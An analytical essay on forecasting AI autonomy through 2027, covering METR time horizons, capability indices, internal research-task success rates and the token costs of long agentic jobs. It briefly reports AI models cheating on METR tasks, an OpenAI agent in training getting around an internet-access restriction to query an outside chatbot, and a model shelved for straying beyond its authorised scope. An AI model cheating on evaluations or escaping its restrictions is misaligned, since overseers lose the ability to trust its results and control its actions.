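Several estimates support the four-month figure. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, gave Kokotajlo's estimate as 4 months and Lifland's as 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

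The 89-day doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, which is 10-fold growth a year instead of 17-fold.

The human completion times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the check couldn't rule out.

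A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

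Frontier models passed through the easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trend since 2024 probably includes some of that easy growth, which is a reason to discount the 89-day figure. But easy growth doesn't explain the twelvefold rise after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that model was already past 30 minutes. A doubling time of about four months seems the most reasonable summary, though if it is off by 10%, growth over a year could be anywhere from 6.6 to 10 times.

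### Above 16 hours

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because few of its test tasks are that long. When hardly any tasks are too difficult for a model, there is little data to determine the lower end of the fitted curve, so a few results can move the estimated time horizon by many hours.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In a June post, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

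METR published an extended measurement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines how public models perform on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

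In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this because a computer can't grade it, so the horizon on coding tasks may overstate progress on much of the work people want to delegate.

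### Evidence from other measures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score, so it doesn't depend on METR's longest tasks. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In September, Epoch put the frontier's growth at 14 points a year, which implies 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold growth. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That rate would imply almost tenfold growth. Both figures are close to the four-month trend, but the conversion was fitted to METR's own data, so they only partly confirm the trend.

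Progress at Anthropic may be faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that most of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of its own models in research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

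Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much". Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

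Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its own models made the ratings. This measure is closer to real work than a benchmark is, but it can't be converted into a task length, because Claude could lead more of the research by doing many more short jobs.

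The time agents spend working has the same weakness. The Russian report says OpenAI's agents went from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, so much of the increase must have come from running them in parallel.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Better evidence comes from how often agents finish the real jobs that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In October, the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

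METR's formula converts these rates into approximate horizons. If we treat the tasks in the two groups as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, a rate of about fivefold a year, which is somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are crude because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% horizons are far outside the range of the data.

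Naam arrives at similar figures for 80% success, 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress badly mislead people about real work.

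Naam's case about the current level of autonomy is strong. Part of the gap could come from METR timing people who are new to a project, but he estimates that effect at up to tenfold, which is too small to explain the whole gap.

The evidence on growth is less clear. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the success rate understates the progress. The slow growth also appears mainly at the 80% success level, where a two-parameter curve is least reliable. At 50%, the rough calculation gives a 2.6-fold improvement in seven months.

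### A threshold for "far more autonomous"

A useful threshold has to be larger than the possible measurement error, which is a factor of 2.3 from the human times alone, and large enough for users to notice the difference. A reasonable threshold would require the best model on general sale by the end of 2027 to have a 50% horizon at least eight times that of the best December 2026 model, on the same tasks and with cheating counted as failure. Its 80% horizon should also be at least four times as long, so that a model can't qualify by occasionally finishing a very long task.

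Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models available can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. Three doublings, an eightfold increase, would bring that to 240 to 320 hours, or six to eight working weeks. If METR has too few tasks that long to measure the change, a gain of 15 ECI points would be a workable substitute, since it corresponds to the same three doublings.

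The baseline models came out in November 2026, which leaves 13 months for three doublings (eightfold growth), or about 4.3 months per doubling. Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months would be fast enough, but Lifland's 4.5 months would be slightly too slow. The 89-day trend is easily fast enough, the 131-day trend is barely fast enough, and the 196-day trend would produce about half the required growth. Growth on OpenAI's research tasks would also fall short, at roughly 6 times for 50% success and less than 2 times for 80%.

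The AI Futures Project now expects far more than this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They count it as having arrived, roughly, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027, but puts his own estimate of the chance of arrival in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

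That forecast can't come from extending the four-month trend. In April, Kokotajlo thought that fully automated coding, an easier milestone, would take an 80% horizon of about one year (2,000 hours) of human work. The ECI conversions that Naam criticises put today's 80% horizon at six to nine hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about eight more doublings, or nearly three years at four months each. By August the group had other methods for its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would mean full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon would.

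The biggest single reason for their new 2027 forecast is METR's assessment of Anthropic, a report whose main evidence is secret. They take it to mean that AI is speeding up its own development five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Previously, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July.

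The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defines it as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could meet the eightfold threshold in 2027 and still be decades from meeting that definition, so these dates are only weak evidence against the forecast. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

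The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since developers began expanding reinforcement learning from a tiny base, and that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Before 2024 the rate was about threefold a year. A full return to that rate would leave 2027 models well short of the threshold, but METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown yet on tasks that a computer can mark.

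### What developers can build and what they will release

The forecast concerns models on sale, which can lag behind what developers have built. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and the third in September or October. The first was still unreleased when METR published its assessment in November. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a four-month lag leaves customers with half the horizon of the best internal model.

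Safety problems repeatedly interrupted work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended pre-release reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models.

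Reuters reported later that month, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision did not depend on the length of task the model could complete.

The effect on what customers could buy was small. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a month after the planned date for 6.1. If the best available horizon doubles every four months, a one-month delay lowers it by about 16%.

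Longer delays for safety work could make the forecast fail. If this work delays the models of late 2027 by two months more than those of 2026, growth over the year falls from 8 times to 5.7 times, which is below the threshold. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei has also called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose it.

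## What a long autonomous task consumes

Longer jobs usually take an AI model more steps, and each step costs more than the one before. At each step the model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a test, and the software running the model adds the result to a record of the job. The model has no memory between steps, so the software sends it the whole record every time, and at step 50 the model rereads everything from the first 49 steps.

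If every step adds *k* tokens to the record, the model reads *k* tokens at step 1, 2*k* at step 2 and *nk* at step *n*. The total is

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ *k* × *n*² ÷ 2

Twice as many steps therefore mean about four times as much input, while output only doubles.

### From 100 steps to 800

Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 reads 1,000 tokens of new input and writes 300 tokens of output at each step. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The new text costs 2 cents a step, and rereading adds a fiftieth of a cent for each earlier step. In dollars, *n* steps cost

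0.02*n* + 0.0001*n*(*n* − 1)

| Steps | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Cost with caching and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million tokens | $42 | $3 | $2.80 |
| 200 | 20 million tokens | $163 | $8 | $5.90 |
| 800 | 320 million tokens | $2,573 | $80 | $24 |

After 100 steps, new text has cost $2 and rereading $1. After 200 steps, each has cost $4, so doubling the job's length multiplies its total cost by about 2.7. By 800 steps, rereading accounts for 80% of the bill. Caching makes rereading much cheaper, but its cost still grows quadratically.

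The formula leaves out the charge for storing text and the cost of rereading the agent's own output, which together would add about 25% to the total. On GPT-6.2 Astra the job would cost about $4 for 100 steps and $12 for 200, because OpenAI charges twice as much for cached input.

Cheaper caching has helped long jobs most. In June, cached input for Fable 5 cost $1 per million tokens, and 100 steps would have cost about $7.50. The same amount now pays for about 190 steps on Fable 5.2, although list prices for input and output have fallen by only 20%.

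### Summarising the record and splitting the work

An agent can replace its record with a summary and continue from it. An agent running on Fable 5.2 eventually has to, because the model can take in at most a million tokens at once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The agent in the example would reach that limit after 1,000 steps.

The last column of the table shows the cost if the agent writes a 5,000-token summary every 50 steps. The cost then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Summarizing saves very little on a 100-step job, but it cuts the cost of an 800-step job by more than two-thirds.

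If an eightfold increase in autonomy meant going from 100 steps to 800, a job would cost about 27 times as much without summaries and 9 times as much with them. Prices would have to fall by a factor of about 8.5 without summaries, or slightly under 3 with them, to keep the increase within the strict tolerance. A better model might need fewer steps for the same job, which would reduce both figures.

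Splitting the work also keeps records short. A lead agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which each keep their own record. Four 50-step jobs cost $5 in total, compared with $8 for one 200-step job, not counting the cost of briefing the subagents and combining their results. But splitting also makes it easy to start a very large job. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and a thousand working 50 steps each would cost about $1,250.

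In practice, both techniques can raise costs. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks. Summarising raised the cost per task by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the type of model. The agents rewrote their summary after every step, which is an expensive method. Output grew by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5, and the agents could not reuse cached text once they had rewritten it. In the Fable example, writing a 5,000-token summary costs 20 cents, ten times as much as the new text in an ordinary step.

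Most of the tasks were also too short for summaries to save much, since a single agent typically made about seven calls to the model. Where the record grew beyond 60,000 tokens per call, summarising halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Summarising also sent some agents into loops. On one question, GPT-5.5 recorded its answer by the ninth call and then took about 300 more actions verifying it. GPT-5.5's average cost per task rose from $0.34 to $2.67.

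Splitting the work among agents raised costs by a factor of 1.7 to 4. GPT-6 Astra was an exception. Its cost fell from $8.46 to $4.76, partly because it gave up on some questions. On tasks that combined database queries with web searches, splitting the work lowered Astra's success rate by about 15 points. The agent that checked the results sometimes rejected usable evidence until Astra abandoned the question.

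### How much agents use, and how much it varies

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model tried to fix all 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified four times, making 16,000 runs in total. The agents never summarised the record of their work, so the model reread all of it at every step.

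An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Nearly all of the extra tokens were input. If the record that the model rereads grows by a similar amount at each step, total input grows quadratically. Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential, which would be faster.

The paper gives two figures for how much repeated runs of the same task vary. The largest gap between any two runs was 30-fold, a figure other papers often repeat. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Someone who gives an agent the same job several times should expect the bill to vary by about a factor of two, and occasionally by much more.

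More expensive runs did not reliably produce better work. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest of the four runs to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents spent more of their time viewing and editing the same files again. Models also used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved, with a difference of under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Buyers pay for failed attempts too, so a finished job costs more on average than a single attempt.

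Human working time was a weak guide to token use. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take a person less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. About 11% of the tasks in the longer group used fewer tokens than the average 15-minute task. The cost per hour of human working time will therefore vary a lot from job to job, and its average could rise or fall simply because people delegate a different mix of work.

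### Where the money goes

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) examines how a task's description affects its cost. Smékal wrote 12 descriptions for each of five SWE-bench tasks and ran Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on each one 15 times at each of three reasoning settings, for a total of 2,700 runs.

About 96% of the input came from the cache. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. New input made up 13% of the cost and cached input about a third. For Sonnet 4.5, however, Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest expense at every stage of the job. Both results are plausible, because the split depends on prices and on the length of the job. In the Fable example, output falls from 40% of the cost at 100 steps to 12% at 800.

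At current prices, output can cost more than input even when there is far less of it. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. At list prices, the output would cost $11,000, nearly twice as much as reading all the input from the cache.

Cutting a full task description down to a short statement of what the user needs raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. Smékal found no measurable effect on the success rate, but Kimi K3 already solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so there was little room for it to change. An average run cost 12 cents at the lowest reasoning setting and 56 cents at the highest. For tasks like these, giving an agent less guidance adds much less to the cost than having it reason longer.

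### A task that costs $8.46 or five cents

Sourati and colleagues also compared models running without summaries or subagents. An average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model. That 154-fold difference is close to the difference in their token prices. GLM got about 15% of the tasks right and Astra about 70%. Each correct answer therefore cost roughly 37 cents with GLM and $12 with Astra, but a buyer would have to work out which of GLM's answers were correct.

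The comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 is more useful, because it scored 69%, almost the same as Astra, for $0.60 a task. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Opus's, and Astra read about five times as many. Most of the extra reading came from the 380 tasks that combined databases with web searches. On those tasks, Astra made 33 calls to the model and read 2.1 million tokens on average, while Opus made seven calls and read 264,000. Astra also succeeded on more of them, 69% to 61%, so the additional steps probably helped.

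The $8.46 looks high for normal use. An average Astra task would cost about $6.80 at the full list price, based on the study's token counts and no discount for cached text. The rest may come from OpenAI's charges for caching text, which are 25% or more above the normal input price. Either way, caching can't have saved much in this test, and a customer whose agent reuses cached text would probably pay far less.

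### Whether newer models use fewer tokens

Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and reports the average cost per task. Most of the figures below are for a model's highest reasoning setting.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.78 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $3.25 |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | $2.34 |
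| September | Claude Fable 5 | $3.14 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.76 |
| *After the index changed* | | |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | $6.24 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.00 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.01 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $26.54 |

The June figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The November figures for OpenAI's models come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests and added demanding coding and science tasks. The rise from $3.76 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2 therefore reflects harder tests as well as a different model.

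Anthropic's best models have been using more tokens. In its September tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many as Fable 5. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. Without the price cut for cached input, it would have cost $5.16 per task, or 64% more. In November, Artificial Analysis counted 275 million output tokens for Fable 5.2, up from 144 million for Fable 5.1 in September, but the tests had changed, which could account for much of the increase.

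Buyers can avoid some of this by choosing a lower setting. Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its score rose from 58 to 66. One setting below the maximum, it scored 65 and cost $2.72 a task, 28% less than at the maximum.

A model with a lower price per token can also use more tokens per task. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at a 26% lower cost per task. Its tokens cost half as much, so it must have used about one and a half times as many.

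OpenAI, by contrast, claims that GPT-6.2 Astra writes 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional work. The cost per task fell by 36% in Artificial Analysis's tests, but price cuts alone could explain the whole drop, since they lowered the cost of a job with 95% cached input by 41%.

OpenAI's own results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, are better evidence of lower token use. The new model cost more than two-thirds less than the old one. Price cuts alone cannot explain this, because the largest was 60%, on cached input. Google has made a smaller improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemini 4 Neon slightly outscored Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

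Newer models don't consistently use fewer tokens, and Zhu's wider data could not show whether the price per task was rising or falling. The forecast's result depends heavily on the baseline model. Fable 5.2 scores three points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the index and costs 6.6 times as much per task. Under the strict tolerance, a 2027 model could cost up to about $12.60 a task and still count as similar to Astra, but it would have to cost at least $8.40 to count as similar to Fable, so only a model between those prices would match both.

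### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an index from the data company Silicon Data showing that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. Together those changes would multiply the bill by 2.75. Tom's Hardware reported that token use grew more than 25-fold in the year to September 2026.

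Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees this as the Jevons paradox. He argues that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work. But lower prices probably explain only part of the increase, because the models also improved. Bain's analysts note that companies keep upgrading to newer models and giving them more complex tasks, which take more tokens. Many companies would have upgraded and assigned harder tasks even if prices had stayed the same.

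Hardware limits how far use can grow. In the earlier example of a 10-trillion-parameter flagship, a rack of 72 chips had enough memory for about 87 jobs with records of 500,000 tokens each. A million such chips could run about 1.2 million agents at once, or around 12 million if their records were a tenth as long. These numbers are illustrative, because the model's size is a guess.

Epoch AI measured the world's capacity for agentic inference growing 4.6-fold a year. If that continues, the number of agents could grow just as fast, provided their models and the length of their records don't change. If the average record doubled in length over a year, the number of agents would grow only about 2.3-fold. Summaries shorten the records, so they save memory as well as money.

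A rising total bill does not refute a forecast of stable unit costs. The bill can be broken down as

total bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

The forecast could be about the price per token or the cost per task, which is that price multiplied by the tokens per task. Bain's figures don't show whether the cost per task rose or fell. Each task cost half as much as before if companies ran 5.5 times as many tasks of the same size, but 2.75 times as much if they ran the same number of tasks and each used 5.5 times as many tokens. Total spending is the same in both cases. Similarly, August's drop in spending by the biggest customers on Ramp's platform could mean cheaper tasks or fewer of them.

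The total bill can still limit how much autonomy companies use. According to Rogelberg, Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, and Bloomberg reported that the company now caps spending at $1,500 per employee a month. At the prices in the Fable example, without summaries, $1,500 would pay for about 500 jobs of 100 steps or 19 jobs of 800 steps. A company with such a cap might keep its agents on short jobs even if the models could handle much longer ones.

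## Whether longer autonomy has been bought with heavier spending

The forecast's fourth premise is that models can work autonomously for longer without spending growing faster than efficiency improves. If a model's 50% time horizon grows by a factor of *h* in a year and the cost of a task at that horizon grows by a factor of *c*, the hourly cost changes by a factor of *c*/*h*.

The threshold for "far more autonomous" is *h* = 8. At that value, the cost per task and the hourly cost can't both stay the same.

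| Cost of the longest task | Hourly cost | Is cost per task within the strict tolerance? | Is hourly cost within it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | An eighth | Yes | No, far cheaper |
| 3 times | About two-fifths | Yes | Yes |
| 8 times | Unchanged | No | Yes |
| 27 times | 3.4 times | No | No |

Both measures stay within the strict tolerance only if the longest task costs between 2.5 and 3.2 times as much. Buyers would be unlikely to object to an eightfold fall in hourly cost. The last row shows the previous section's agent going from 100 steps to 800 at constant prices without summarising its record. If it does summarise, the job costs 9 times as much and the hourly cost barely rises.

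### Ord's argument that hourly costs are rising

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that time horizons may have grown partly because of heavier spending on each task. He estimated that over seven years, models' parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Better methods offset some of the added cost. But if *c* has been larger than *h*, the best agents have become more expensive relative to people while taking on longer tasks.

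*c* can't be inferred from METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps an agent running until extra tokens stop helping, and sometimes long after that. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against spending. Both scales are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. The line for human engineers is at about $120 an hour, while a model's curve rises steeply and then flattens.

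Ord marked two points on each curve. The first, the sweet spot, is where the hourly cost is lowest. Just beyond it, 10% more spending extends the horizon by less than 10%. The second, the saturation point, is where 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%, a cut-off he concedes is somewhat arbitrary. At that rate, spending ten times as much would extend the horizon by only about a quarter.

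| | Cheaper work | Work near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 an hour at its sweet spot | $350 an hour for 1.5-hour tasks |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour for 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | $13 an hour where its plateau begins |
| Human engineer | $120 an hour | $120 an hour |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a task that takes a person 45 minutes and $240 for one that takes two hours. The second task is 2.7 times as long but costs about 25 times as much.

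Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't continue, and that practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind the trend.

Ord acknowledged the weaknesses of his analysis. The chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's prices, so their true costs could be several times lower. Some curves jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until the last moment. Ord also compared costs with time horizons instead of release dates and did not calculate a trend.

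If METR overestimated GPT-5's price by the same factor throughout, the 25-fold increase would still be right. But the comparison with human wages would be wrong, and o3 might never have cost more than an engineer. If the models with long horizons only looked expensive, the correlation between horizon and hourly cost would also be weaker.

### Pushing one model or building a better one

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out in a comment to Ord that METR's curves show what happens when METR cuts an agent off early. They therefore don't show the best result possible on a given budget. An agent that knows it has $10 to spend might work quite differently from one that METR interrupts at $10.

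Dividing a budget by a time horizon can also exaggerate the hourly cost. Suppose an agent can spend up to $240 on each task. It solves two-hour tasks for about $10 each but needs the full $240 to solve a few eight-hour ones, and those longer successes help raise its 50% horizon to two hours. Ord's method would give $120 an hour, although a typical two-hour task costs only $5 an hour. His figures near the plateau are probably too high for this reason, but this hypothetical example doesn't show by how much.

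More importantly for the forecast, each curve describes a single model as spending on it increases, whereas the forecast compares one year's models with the next. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons why a task's cost can rise. The model may be doing a bigger job, which would also cost more for a person to do, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second makes agents less competitive with people.

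Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, then much faster near the model's limit. A better model extends the proportional part to longer tasks. With this kind of progress, *c* equals *h*, and developers can repeat it without the hourly cost ever approaching a human wage. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was like this, but his charts use invented data. He allows for exceptions, such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

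His account is more plausible than a simple extension of Ord's curves, because developers keep releasing models with higher limits. But it supports the forecast only on hourly cost. If *c* equals *h* and the horizon grows eightfold, the longest task costs eight times as much.

### Denain's reply

Denain answered Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that users pay for those steps every time. But Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, and Denain argues that costs fall after launch.

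Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort used 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of them right. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is roughly fivefold a year, the bottom of his very rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. At tenfold a year, a $50,000 job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

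The reply shows that last year's autonomy gets cheap, as the price studies found for test scores, but it doesn't show that next year's autonomy will be cheap when it arrives. To estimate that cost, we also need to know what the longer tasks would cost without any efficiency gain, which is *r* in the *r*/*g* formula. The table shows the resulting *c* for a task eight times as long under three assumptions.

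| Cost of the longer task without efficiency gains | Cost if efficiency improves 5-fold | Cost if it improves 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times, in proportion to its length | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |
| 27 times, from rereading a growing record | 5.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 512 times, from pushing one model harder | 102 times | 51 times |

The last row assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes eight times as much computing, a rate Greenblatt suggests for some easily checked work. Three doublings then take 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times as much. If developers relied on heavier use of existing models, the forecast would fail on every measure of running cost. If costs rise in proportion to length, Denain's efficiency gains keep the cost per task within the strict tolerance.

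But a new frontier model can't benefit from all of those gains, because some come from distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers), which doesn't help the best model. Denain also thinks models below some size may be unable to do general agentic work at all. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

His FrontierMath example doesn't have this problem. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship, and its savings came from using fewer tokens rather than from a lower price per token. A frontier model can offer that kind of saving at release.

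Timing also limits how much falling prices can support the forecast. If a 2027 model's longest tasks cost ten times too much, prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year would take 12 to 17 months to make them affordable, and 2027 would be over by then.

Denain was also answering Ord's separate argument about training. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times as much computing to answer questions raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord inferred that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing for answering questions would take about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. If longer horizons followed the same rule, developers could not keep training costs level for long.

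Denain thinks the evidence is too thin for that conclusion. OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's computing axis, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as fast with added computing under one training method as under another.

### What a finished job costs

All of these costs are per attempt, and at a 50% horizon half the attempts fail. METR (2026) describes a measure by Erol and colleagues called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. It gives the expected bill for someone who keeps trying until the job is done, provided each attempt is independent. Somebody also has to check the work, so a fuller version is

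cost per success = (cost of tokens + cost of review) ÷ success rate

This example uses Opus 4.6 on tasks at its 50% and 80% horizons. It assumes that the model's tokens cost $5 for each hour the task would take a human, an engineer costs $120 an hour, and checking an attempt takes a tenth of the time the engineer would need to do the task.

| | 12-hour task, 50% success | 70-minute task, 80% success |
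|---|---|---|
| Engineer does the job | $1,440 | $140 |
| Tokens for one attempt | $60 | $6 |
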